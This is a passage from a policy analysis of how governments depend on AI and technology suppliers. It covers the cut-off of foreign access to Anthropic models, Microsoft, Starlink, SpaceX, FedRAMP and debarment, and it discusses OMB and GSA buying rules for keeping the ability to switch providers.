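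This dispute mattered more for safety than the loss of Fable did, because the institute's tests help Britain form its own estimate of *p*, the chance of serious harm. Without them, ministers would have to rely on what the provider or the US government told them. The US government, meanwhile, was getting more information. When the June controls ended, Anthropic promised to let it evaluate models and safety measures before release, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*.

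Under the executive order of 2 June, the American government also gets its voluntary previews before any other "trusted partner". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics and into national security. Allied governments have little formal say there and may have to ask for access as a favour, as in October.

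### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

A provider can also cut off a foreign government on its own initiative. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft (2025) opened a formal review nine days later and said that its standard terms prohibited such use.

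On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that Microsoft had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. The company had examined its own business records and had not looked at the ministry's data. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

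The Guardian's sources said the Israeli military had used the stored calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza, and that Azure had helped to transcribe and translate the calls. Israel's signals intelligence service, Unit 8200, apparently didn't wait for Microsoft's decision. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that the data seem to have left the Netherlands after the Guardian published its investigation, and that the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. The unit had 50 days between the first article and the cut-off, while Anthropic's foreign customers had none in June 2026.

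Israel was also well placed to leave Microsoft because it already had other suppliers. Under the Nimbus programme, Amazon and Google had agreed to build data centres in Israel to keep government and security data away from foreign regulators. Microsoft had no such contract. Storing the data in Israel protects it from a Dutch court, but gives much less protection if Amazon or the US government decides to end the service.

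Microsoft finished its review in June 2026 and announced stricter checks before it signs deals with security agencies. If Unit 8200 moved to Amazon, Microsoft's decision ended the company's part in the surveillance without stopping it.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine has had few alternatives to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Its forces have used Starlink to coordinate units and operate drones since the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Starlink isn't an AI model, but it creates the same problem for the government, which relies in wartime on a foreign company that decides where the service works.

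In September 2022, Ukrainian sea drones heading for the Russian fleet in Crimea had no Starlink connection near the coast. Elon Musk later said that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk had originally said that he ordered engineers to switch the coverage off, but Isaacson accepted Musk's correction. In either account, Musk had a decisive say over a Ukrainian military operation.

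A second dispute is about whether Musk cut existing Starlink coverage. Reuters reported in July 2025 that he had ordered a shutdown in parts of southern Ukraine, including areas of Kherson, during a counteroffensive in late September 2022, and that troops had lost communications. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate.

The provider's home state may have used Starlink as leverage too. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access while pressing it to sign a deal on minerals. Musk called this false. In March he wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse without Starlink but that he would never turn it off. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, replied that his country was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's service and would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable.

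Ukraine and its backers had a strong reason to replace SpaceX, but Ukraine kept using Starlink because no other network could take over at that scale. In the spring of 2025 it had roughly 50,000 Starlink terminals and fewer than 1,000 on the rival network of the French company Eutelsat, which Germany was paying for.

### What governments have bought and built

Britain signed its main agreements with American AI companies before any of them cut off its access. *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* (Kirkwood, 2025) describes three of these agreements.

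| Provider | Scope of the agreement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (July 2025) | Security research, possible investment in data centres, and use of its models in areas such as justice, defence and education |
| Google Cloud (July 2025) | Free training for civil servants and wider use of its services in public institutions |
| Anthropic | Led to the use of its models in a government smartphone app |

None of the three appears to have a published price. The OpenAI agreement is a non-binding memorandum, so Britain can easily leave it, but OpenAI isn't obliged to keep serving Britain either.

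After the June order, British officials began an urgent study of what losing new American models would cost the economy. The study would give an official estimate of much of *L*, but no result appears to be public. The government is also spending £1.1 billion on computing equipment and has a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies, according to Fakti.bg, citing the Financial Times. Together that is a little over $2 billion. Anthropic raised nearly 40 times as much on the stock market in November 2026, so the British money can support specialised companies but won't create a domestic rival to Anthropic.

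The European Commission presented its own plan on 3 June, nine days before the cut-off. It aims for about €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, though the Commission has not settled who will pay. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. But Nolan reports that a strong European sovereignty standard would apply to only about 10% of cloud contracts, and that the rest would stay open to all suppliers.

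The main European alternative for language models is the French company Mistral. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets it run Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. It did not give a price. Mistral's models still lag behind the American ones, so a ministry that chooses them accepts weaker performance in exchange for protection against a cut-off that may never happen.

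Whether an American provider can cut off a foreign government depends partly on who controls the copy of the model. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that hosting American services on French soil would not stop the Americans from switching them off. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which summarises the paper *Sovereign by necessity?*, recommends running frontier AI locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch". Both can be right, because an American company that runs the model in a French data centre can end the service, but it can't switch off a fixed copy that the customer holds itself, as on the Pentagon's classified networks. The provider would have to agree to hand over that copy, though, the US government might have to allow the export, and a dispute could still end the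 updates.

Openly published models, which anyone can download and run, avoid some of these problems, but many of the best are Chinese, and the United States has reportedly considered restricting their use at home. The Surrey authors point out that if allies had to do the same, Washington would control both their main supply and their fallback. They recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee would make a sudden cut-off more embarrassing for Washington, though an ally could hardly enforce the guarantee.

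### More cautious, or readier to leave?

A government that fears losing access may pay for a substitute instead of trying not to offend its provider, as the Pentagon did after the Venezuela raid. A substitute also makes regulation less risky. In the earlier example, a substitute that reduces *L* from 20 to 5 lowers the government's threshold from 50% to 20%.

So far there is better evidence of governments trying to leave foreign providers. Before June, the European Parliament had replaced Google's search engine with the French Qwant, and according to Nolan, Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved Microsoft off public-sector infrastructure, presumably only in some offices. These products have adequate substitutes. No government appears to have given up American frontier models altogether because of the June order. Britain is extending its use of frontier AI, and the fear of attacks by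 advanced AI gives it a reason to depend on the technology more. Ministers plan to build on two pilots that found more than 1,000 weaknesses in British government systems, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

There is little evidence that fear of losing access to AI has softened regulation. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who founded an initiative for European technology, said the Commission had weakened its procurement rules under pressure from Washington. She campaigns for stronger rules, and even if she is right, the Commission may have been worried about trade rather than AI access.

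Britain's behaviour is also hard to interpret. In his October speech announcing the return of testing access, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. A government afraid of losing access might well act this way, but Britain had relied on voluntary agreements with AI companies long before June. Dependence evidently doesn't rule out regulation, since Australia has no frontier provider of its own and is planning binding rules for 2027.

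No public document shows a government dropping or weakening a safety rule because it feared a cut-off. There is also no known case of a provider or the United States cutting off a government for regulating AI, so *q* is little more than a guess. The June order was a response to a weakness in Fable's safeguards, and Microsoft acted over a breach of its terms. The closest case is the reported threat to Ukraine's Starlink service, but Musk denied it, and the alleged aim was a minerals deal.

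## Older suppliers that governments could not easily drop

The US government, like Ukraine, would struggle to replace SpaceX. In June 2025, the Trump administration looked into cancelling the company's contracts and concluded that it needed most of them. American agencies have relied on Microsoft and the large arms makers for much longer than on any AI provider, and those companies have also mostly kept their contracts, even after serious failures or misconduct.

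### The review of SpaceX's contracts

The review followed the public quarrel in which Trump threatened to end Elon Musk's government contracts. SpaceX's were worth about $22 billion, according to Reuters' *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say*. The White House told the Defense Department and NASA to collect details of the SpaceX contracts while it considered retaliating. On 9 June, a GSA official asked these and other agencies for "scorecards" listing each contract's value and whether a viable alternative existed. *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes the aim as finding waste.

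Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reports that officials found most of SpaceX's contracts essential to the Defense Department and NASA. The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Just Can’t Quit Elon Musk’s SpaceX* adds that only a few could face further scrutiny. The agencies were rating their own contracts and were unlikely to call them dispensable, but the Pentagon's launch plans support their conclusion. In April 2025, the Pentagon had divided $13.5 billion in launch contracts among SpaceX, United Launch Alliance and Blue Origin. Fidelity's *SpaceX, ULA, Blue Origin clinch $13.5 billion-dollar Pentagon launch contracts* reports that SpaceX would still get the vast majority of the first year's missions, and that it launches far more often than the other two. Those two companies could not have taken over SpaceX's work, even though they were also under contract.

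Musk's companies later got more government work, including xAI's Pentagon contract in July 2025 and SpaceX's agreement for classified networks in May 2026.

Officials considered dropping SpaceX but gave up the idea after asking what leaving would involve. In its quarrel with Anthropic, the administration ordered Claude's removal before telling contractors to report how much they relied on it.

The threshold formula helps to compare the two decisions. Nobody claimed that SpaceX's rockets were dangerous, so *p* × *H* was about zero, and the administration could gain only *B*, the value it placed on punishing the company. Against this stood the cost of replacing SpaceX, *C*, and the chance that Musk would retaliate, *q*, multiplied by the damage he could do, *L*. Since the contracts survived, officials presumably judged that

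*B* < *C* + *q* × *L*.

Officials were angry in both quarrels, but Claude was much easier to replace than SpaceX's rockets. Anthropic had also promised to keep supplying the government during a handover, while Musk had talked of retiring the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts. The government's dependence on SpaceX probably explains much of the difference in outcome. Other factors may have contributed, since Musk was a former ally of Trump's and their quarrel may have eased before anyone had to decide whether to drop SpaceX.

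### Microsoft's free upgrade

Microsoft strengthened its position in government partly through a free offer, which ProPublica investigated in 2024. In the summer of 2021, after a series of cyberattacks on federal agencies, President Biden asked technology companies to help improve the government's security. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. Microsoft also offered agencies on its cheaper G3 licence the security features of the G5 licence free for up to a year. The G5 costs almost 60% more at retail, and agencies had resisted buying it for years.

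An earlier free trial of a single security tool had attracted fewer agencies than Microsoft wanted. This time the company sent consultants into the agencies to install the products and train the staff. Its salespeople also advised agencies to save money by dropping rival security products that the G5 made redundant. Insiders called this the "take-out" strategy. An agency that followed the advice gave up the products it could have gone back to when the free year ended.

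Former salespeople told ProPublica that every Defense Department customer that took the offer, including all the military services, began paying for the G5 at renewal in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies upgraded too. Two competitors, Trellix and Proofpoint, said they lost federal business.

Microsoft answered that it had responded to an urgent White House request, and that agencies were free to buy elsewhere but kept the upgrades because the products worked well. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, also said "we knew it worked". The renewals don't show whether agencies were satisfied or trapped, because customers renew in either case. ProPublica's sources were mostly anonymous, and the most prominent named one now works for Trellix. But several independently described lock-in as the plan, and three said that a Microsoft vice president had asked for forecasts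 of which agencies would become paying customers. Microsoft called such forecasting routine. By December 2024, the FTC was investigating whether the company's bundling broke antitrust law, according to Android Authority's *Microsoft faces FTC investigation for reeling in federal contracts with freebies* (2024).

### What agencies bought after the 2023 hack

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They forged the digital tokens that prove a user's identity, using a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021.

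The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of government and industry experts, concluded that the hack "was preventable and should never have occurred". The Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul. It wrote that Microsoft should consider delaying new features until it had made substantial security improvements. In its executive summary, the Board asked Microsoft to reform but did not advise agencies to buy from other suppliers.

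The State Department had discovered the hack itself, using a detailed access log that came only with the G5 licence. This makes the agencies' decision to pay for the upgrade easier to defend. It also means that a failure in Microsoft's basic product gave customers a reason to buy its more expensive one.

Within weeks of the Board's report, the Defense Department drafted a memo telling all its components to install the full set of E5 products, Microsoft's most expensive licence, by June 2025. Schmitt and Wyden (2024), a Republican and a Democratic senator, objected that the department was "doubling down on a failed strategy". They warned that if Microsoft provided most of the department's office software, security, cloud and operating systems, an adversary might need to breach only one company. They wanted the department to buy from several vendors and use more open-source software, to limit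 the damage from any one flaw. The Pentagon replied that it would keep using Microsoft, according to TechRadar's *Despite hack and senate complaints, Pentagon says it will continue Microsoft usage*.

In May 2026, the War Department announced a five-year, $9.7 billion agreement for Microsoft products. The department said the agreement would replace dozens of separate contracts, require no new funding and save $422 million annually. If the savings are real, a buyer who can't easily leave can still get a lower price by buying in bulk. But CNA's *Pentagon awards Microsoft $9.7 billion deal in bid to cut costs* notes that the agreement also gives Microsoft a guaranteed foothold across the armed forces. Less than three months earlier, Kirsten Davies, who announced the agreement, had ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products. She said the Microsoft agreement would support "uninterrupted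 operational continuity".

Agencies did get some fixes. After the hack, Microsoft promised to give customers better security logs without charging for the premium licence. In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that the company used engineers in China to maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems, a problem the department had not found itself despite being a huge customer. Microsoft soon ended the practice.

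### A security approval that rested on existing use

ProPublica later uncovered a case in which officials gave dependence on a supplier as a reason for accepting a security risk. In April 2020, the cloud-approval programme FedRAMP began reviewing GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. The reviewers wanted diagrams of how data moves between servers and where it is encrypted. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still didn't have them, according to ProPublica. In October 2023, FedRAMP ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again.

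By then, Microsoft's GCC High was hard for FedRAMP to refuse because agencies were already using it. FedRAMP's rules allowed them to use a service during its review. The Justice Department had deployed GCC High in 2020, and other agencies and military contractors followed. At a meeting in December 2023, the Justice Department's chief information officer sat beside Microsoft's representative and criticised FedRAMP's work.

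A new FedRAMP team restarted the review in 2024. It managed to examine only two of the many services in GCC High and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved the product anyway on 26 December, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that refusing "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H".

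This is better evidence for the hesitation argument than anything in the AI cases, because the reviewers recorded their reasoning. The approval has other explanations, though. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and never received the team's criticism, and its representative complained that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. A missing diagram also doesn't prove that the data is unprotected. The Justice Department considered the service an improvement on its old data centres, so going back to them might have been less safe. According to ProPublica's cautionary tales, FedRAMP also lacked the resources to continue the dispute.

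The rule that let agencies use the product before the review ended was probably the main reason it became hard to refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the possible harm *H* is 100 for each agency. Before an agency adopts the service, refusing it means a loss of only 1, because the old system still works, so refusal is justified if the probability of harm is above 1%. Once the agency has moved its data and retired the old system, the loss is 10 and the threshold rises to 10%, although the reviewers have learned nothing reassuring about the service. With a hundred such agencies, the harm and the loss would grow in proportion, and the threshold would stay at 10%. A slow review therefore makes refusal harder to justify if customers can adopt the product while they wait.

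### "Too big to debar"

An agency can leave a supplier by not renewing its contract. Debarment, a much more severe step, excludes a company from new government contracts for misconduct. Suspension excludes it temporarily, usually during an investigation. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, thought Microsoft's free offer might have broken the purchasing rules. Companies can be banned for that, but he told ProPublica that a ban was highly unlikely for one as large as Microsoft.

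Stevenson and Wagoner (2011), in *FCPA Sanctions*, discuss penalties under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids companies to bribe foreign officials. They argue that the government relies on a small group of large companies for equipment and services, so these companies are almost immune from debarment, or "too big to debar". Fines alone don't deter them, because the contracts are worth far more and the chance of being caught is low.

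A simple calculation makes the argument clearer. Let *d* be the chance that investigators detect a bribe, *F* the fine, *e* the chance of debarment after detection, and *K* the profit the company would lose if debarred. A company that gains *G* from the bribe is deterred only if

*d* × (*F* + *e* × *K*) > *G*.

Suppose a bribe earns a company $100 million, the chance of detection is 10%, the fine is $200 million, and debarment would cost the company $2 billion. Without debarment, the expected penalty is only $20 million. To deter the bribe, the government would have to debar the company in more than 40% of detected cases.

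Actual debarment rates are far below that. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found debarment in 2 of 427 foreign bribery cases, or about 0.5%, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the “Too Big to Debar” Problem a Problem?* (2015). POGO, a group that monitors government spending, says in *New Podcast* that US agencies had never imposed a company-wide suspension or debarment for foreign bribery at the time of Stevenson and Wagoner's article. The OECD's figure covers several countries and doesn't separate large companies from small ones. If governments hardly ever debar small companies for bribery either, company size can't be the main explanation for the low rate.

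The US government declined to debar the British arms maker BAE because of the possible "collateral consequences". The following year, it awarded BAE contracts worth more than $6 billion, Stevenson and Wagoner report. They recommend that the government buy from more companies so that the threat of debarment becomes believable.

The law firm Sheppard Mullin replies in *Mandatory Debarment for FCPA Violations?* that this misunderstands debarment, which it says should protect the government from future misconduct rather than add to the punishment for past crimes. The firm calls debarment the corporate "death penalty". In 2010, the House of Representatives passed a bill to make debarment mandatory for foreign bribery, but the Senate never acted on it.

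The firm's argument suggests a more innocent reason to keep a company like BAE, since a supplier that has replaced the managers responsible and improved its controls may no longer be a threat. But "collateral consequences" are a reason to keep even a company that is still a threat. The Global Anticorruption Blog expresses less certainty that debarment has a single purpose and says a government might also want to use it to increase a penalty. It also discusses a proposal for partial debarment, which would exclude a company from only some contracts. That would lower *C* and might make officials more willing to act.

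The protective purpose is the relevant one for AI, because a government that orders a dangerous model offline wants to prevent future harm. Paying a fine for an earlier incident does not make the model safer. The usual argument for keeping a large contractor therefore applies to an AI provider only after it has fixed the fault.

### What made agencies stay

Agencies treated these suppliers very differently from Claude.

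| Supplier | Officials' complaint | Replacement at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, 2025 | Trump's quarrel with Musk | Two companies that launched far less often | Most contracts judged essential |
| Microsoft, 2023–2026 | Hacked government email | Other vendors, after a costly move | Pentagon bought more |
| GCC High, 2024 | Missing security documentation | Costly to move once in use | Approved with a warning |
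| BAE | Foreign corruption | Few comparable companies | Not debarred |
| Claude in civilian offices, 2026 | Dispute over military use | Rival models already in place | Often gone within days |
| Claude in the Pentagon, 2026 | Dispute over military use | Rival models not yet integrated | Removed in about seven months |

How quickly a replacement could take over the work is a better predictor of whether a government drops a supplier than the number of rivals is. In 2025 the Pentagon had two other launch companies and many other software vendors, but moving its work to them would have taken a long time. Most civilian agencies could leave Claude within days because they already had ChatGPT or Gemini running.

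Agencies did not consistently act more firmly when they suffered the harm themselves. In Microsoft's case, Chinese hackers read American officials' email, and the Pentagon still bought more from the company. The harm seems to have led agencies to demand repairs and better security tools, which was easier than changing suppliers. The BAE case does fit the pattern of weaker action when others are harmed, because foreign corruption mostly hurts people outside the US government. Agencies also did not always act more firmly where they had more evidence. They removed Claude, although they had more evidence against Microsoft's security than against Claude.

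These cases are few and unrepresentative. Reporters write about suppliers that the government can't drop, and they rarely notice when an agency lets a contract expire. The cases can show what makes leaving hard, but not how often agencies fail to leave when they should.

### Where AI models resemble these suppliers

ProPublica compares Microsoft's free upgrade with the nominal prices of the 2025 AI deals and warns agencies that their costs could rise sharply later. In both cases, the supplier made its product easy to adopt and harder to give up. But Microsoft encouraged its customers to drop its competitors, whereas agencies could accept several AI companies' offers at once. Agencies will lose that advantage if they keep only one company to save money.

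FedRAMP, which now has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, also approves AI services. GSA says the programme has stronger oversight than before and that its job is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk themselves. If agencies adopt a model widely before anyone has examined it properly, reviewers could face the same choice they did with GCC High.

A model is much quicker to replace than a rocket. A launch company has to build and fly more rockets to take over SpaceX's missions, but an AI company can simply make more copies of its model. The State Department changed the model behind its chatbot in a weekend, and even the Pentagon needed only months. But copies need chips to run on, and the NSA reportedly wanted Mythos partly because intelligence agencies lacked enough new chips to run the latest rival models. A chip shortage could leave the government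 with several good AI companies under contract but only one that can handle the work, much as has happened with launches.

Replacing a provider quickly also helps only if the replacement is safer. All four leading chatbots failed GAO's test in 2026, so switching between them would not have fixed that fault. If every provider had the same weakness, an agency that relies on AI would be in much the same position as NASA without SpaceX.

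The cloud service that hosts a model is harder to replace than the model. An agency that uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft can change the model and keep its email, files and security tools, but if the fault were in Microsoft's cloud, the agency would have to move all of them. An order against a single model should therefore meet less resistance inside the government than an order against the company that hosts it.

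Some AI providers also sell the government other things that it can't do without. The *C* for replacing Grok might be small, but officials would also have to consider *q* × *L*, the risk to everything else they buy from its owner, SpaceX. Anthropic had no launch services that it could withhold. An agency could therefore be reluctant to act against a chatbot that it hardly uses, and no one could tell why from the number of users.

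## Buying rules meant to keep governments able to switch

Agencies that took Microsoft's free upgrade gave up their other security products, then faced the full price a year later. Federal buying rules for AI are meant to prevent this by making agencies consider, before they sign, how they would leave. The rules deal well with an agency's data but less well with the tools its staff build around a model. They mostly exclude military and intelligence systems, where leaving has been hardest.

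### What agencies must put in their contracts

On 3 April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, issued a memorandum on buying AI. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), usually called M-25-22, tells agencies to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor".

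Under OMB memo M-25-22, agencies must include contract terms that keep switching vendors affordable. OMB's examples are having the old vendor help train the new one, portable data and models, rights to code written under the contract, and clear prices. Contracts must also forbid vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. Once an agency decides not to renew, it should agree with the vendor on the format in which data will be returned and when access will end.

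Agencies can realistically demand portable data, because a vendor can export documents and saved conversations at little cost. Demanding a portable model is useful mainly when a contractor has built or tuned the model for the agency, since OpenAI won't hand over ChatGPT to a departing customer. An agency that leaves Claude can take its files and the text of its prompts, but it still has to get another model to work with them.

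OMB also advised agencies to favour vendors that avoid minimum spending requirements, bulk discounts and other pricing that concentrates purchases on one company. The later OneGov agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic follow at least part of this advice, since they have no minimum orders. M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to renewals after that date, so it did not cover the $1 offers when they were made about seven weeks earlier.

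### When an agency has to stop

The second memorandum, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" uses, in which the model's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. These would usually include deciding who gets a benefit but would not include drafting a memo.

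Before an agency uses AI in this way, it must test the system and write an impact assessment. Afterwards it must monitor the results, train the staff who rely on them and let affected people appeal to a human. If a use doesn't meet these minimum practices, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Agencies had a year to document that they were complying.

This is an own-use ban that an agency imposes on itself, and as written it ignores *C*, the agency's loss from stopping. But OMB allows agencies to take *C* into account through a waiver. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice if following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". If a benefits office has skipped the required testing and can no longer process claims without its model, that reliance is a legal ground for continuing to use the model untested. Kirsten Davies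 allowed something similar at the Pentagon when she exempted mission-critical work that had no alternative to Claude.

Waivers have a sensible purpose, since cutting off claims processing could hurt more people than an untested model would. To limit abuse, OMB requires the chief AI officer to make the decision personally, renew it every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, so outsiders can see how often an agency kept using a model out of need.

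Neither memorandum covers AI used in a national security system, and M-25-22 exempts the intelligence agencies altogether. OMB's rules on avoiding lock-in therefore apply to the civilian offices that could stop using Claude in a weekend, but not to Maven or the NSA's work with Mythos. OMB notes that other policies govern national security systems, including the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI.

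### GSA's contract clause

M-25-22 leaves each agency to negotiate its own wording. GSA, which sells AI to the rest of the government, has since written a standard clause. It published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, the day Davies signed her memo on removing Claude.

Parts of the draft would have made it much easier for agencies to leave a vendor. Vendors would have had to let agencies export everything, including conversation histories and custom knowledge bases, in open formats and with enough detail to rebuild it on another system. Before retiring a model, a vendor would have had to make a reasonable effort to let the agency use it alongside its successor, for 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one.

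Other parts of the GSA clause protected the government from the vendor's rules. The vendor had to grant an "irrevocable" licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract, a term similar to the one Anthropic had refused to accept from the Pentagon. The system also "must not refuse" a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) describes these terms as a ban on safety restrictions and an extension of the Pentagon's demand to every AI vendor.

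The second description is slightly overstated, because GSA added that vendors wouldn't have to retrain a model or change its weights. A vendor could presumably have complied by switching off the filters that run alongside the model and leaving the refusals the model learned in training. But the draft doesn't explain how a system that "must not refuse" could keep those refusals.

GSA revised the clause twice after criticism from industry and adopted it on 28 September.

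| | March draft | June draft | Adopted clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | AI sold to the government or used in doing contract work | Any language model that processes government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited | Ban on foreign components removed | Vendors must maximise use of American systems |
| Government may suspend use | Until performance problems are fixed | Until performance problems are fixed | At any time |
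| Vendor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs, in some cases | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |
| Conflict with the vendor's terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |

The June draft pulled back from the licence for any lawful purpose, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That matters more than the last row of the table might suggest, because a clause that overrides a vendor's usage policy changes little unless it also gives the government a right that the policy denies.

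The adopted version lets an agency suspend use "at any time", as quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. This right is the most useful one in an emergency because the agency no longer has to point to a performance problem first and can act on a warning before anything goes wrong. The right can be included in a contract at no cost, but the agency incurs *C* when it suspends use.

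The vendor's share of the removal costs won't reduce *C* much. The vendor owes it only if the government terminates a contract because of the vendor's failings, and FedScoop reports that the limit is a quarter of the affected order's value. If GSA added the clause to an order for Gemini at 47 cents, Google would owe at most 12 cents, even if thousands of employees had to switch to another product.

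The clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA planned to add it to its schedule in a 6 November update. The clause is a "class deviation", a change to GSA's regulations that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may add it to older contracts but don't have to, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

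Many agencies get a model through a reseller or a company that has built it into other software. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that these vendors are responsible for meeting the clause even if they don't control the model, and may depend on the developer to tell them about changes and security incidents. They can promise an agency prompt notice only if the developer has promised them the same.

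### What makes a model replaceable

The Defense Department relied on one model, which Emil Michael called a mistake, and has since signed up several providers. Most of the remaining work of making a model replaceable is technical.

Each provider's programming interface takes requests in a slightly different form. An agency can have its programs send all requests in one format to a gateway, which translates them for the provider. An engineer can then change models by changing a setting in the gateway instead of rewriting every program.

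The gateway delivers the request but can't ensure that the new model answers it equally well. For that, an agency needs a set of past tasks with answers that its experts have checked. It runs the tasks on the new model and rewrites the prompts that no longer work. For independent tests, OMB already requires agencies to use data they have defined, and says vendors shouldn't have access to it. The obvious purpose is to stop vendors from tuning a model to the test, but following the rule also gives an agency a test it can use on any model.

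The second model also needs advance security approval for the network where it would run. Giving it a small share of the real work is probably the best way to keep it ready, because staff then notice when an update breaks something.

All of this costs money in years when nothing goes wrong. In the earlier invented example, an agency lost 0.2 units of work a day without a model, or 20 units if a substitute took 100 days and 1 unit if it took five. Having a substitute ready therefore saves 19 units whenever the agency loses its main model. If keeping it ready costs 2 units a year, the expense is worthwhile when the yearly chance of losing the main model is above

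2 ÷ 19 ≈ 10.5%.

Few officials would have put the chance that high before 2026, when agencies had to stop using Claude in February and part of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June.

A copy of the model on the government's own computers gives further protection against a cut-off. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the agency doesn't need a provider's cooperation. But the agency needs enough chips to run it, and may have to accept a weaker model.

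GSA's clause makes some of these models harder to use as a reserve. Contractors don't have to apply its rules on foreign control to "fully open" models, whose developers also publish their training data and code. According to FedScoop, they do have to apply them to models that are only open-weight. Most of the best-known open models, including the Chinese ones, are only open-weight. One reason for the distinction is that a model's parameters alone don't fully show how its developer trained it.

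### When all the substitutes have the same fault

Suppose an agency has four interchangeable providers. If one has to stop, moving its work takes five days, and by the figures above *C* is 1. With a possible harm *H* of 100, the government would stop that provider once it estimated the chance of harm to be above 1%.

Now suppose that all four models have the same dangerous fault and that repairing it takes each company 100 days. Moving work from one to another prevents no harm, so the government has to stop all four. The agency then loses

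0.2 × 100 = 20 units,

and the threshold is 20%, exactly what it would be with one provider and no substitute. The agency has paid for three extra providers, and for this decision they make no difference.

Such a fault is quite plausible, because the companies train their models with similar methods and on much of the same public text. All four leading chatbots failed GAO's test of their safeguards. Several models may also run in the same company's cloud, where one security flaw could expose them all.

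Having several providers still helps if some fix the fault sooner than others. If the four repairs take 10, 30, 60 and 100 days, the agency can go back to work after 10 days and loses 2 units. An agency with only one of these providers, and no way of knowing in advance which is fastest, would wait 50 days on average and lose 10 units. Switching works only if the first company to finish has enough chips to serve the others' customers too. It doesn't work in a general halt, where no company may resume until the government lifts the order.

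Having several providers could make a general halt harder to order. A manager who has seen one model replace another within days will be more willing to build essential work around AI and let the old procedure lapse. If the agency's loss without any AI then grows from 0.2 to 0.3 units a day, it loses 30 units in a 100-day halt, and the threshold for ordering one rises to 30%. The Pentagon's policy protects it from another dispute like the one with Anthropic, but may make it less able to work without any AI.

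To prepare for a general halt order, an agency would need a fallback that the order is unlikely to cover, such as an older, weaker model or staff who still know how to do the work by hand.

### Have agencies practised?

No federal agency appears to have published results from a planned exercise in working without its AI models. Agencies already run similar exercises for losing a building or a computer network.

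OMB comes close to asking agencies to test switching off their AI. Under M-25-21, agencies must have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that isn't performing properly, and their impact assessments must consider the effects of not using AI as well as using it. But an agency can write both documents without ever switching anything off. The people who write them may also not know that a colleague in another office relies on the model for routine work.

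The removal of Claude gave most civilian agencies unplanned practice, but only in changing models. The Pentagon staff who went back to searching data in Excel got some practice in working without a model.

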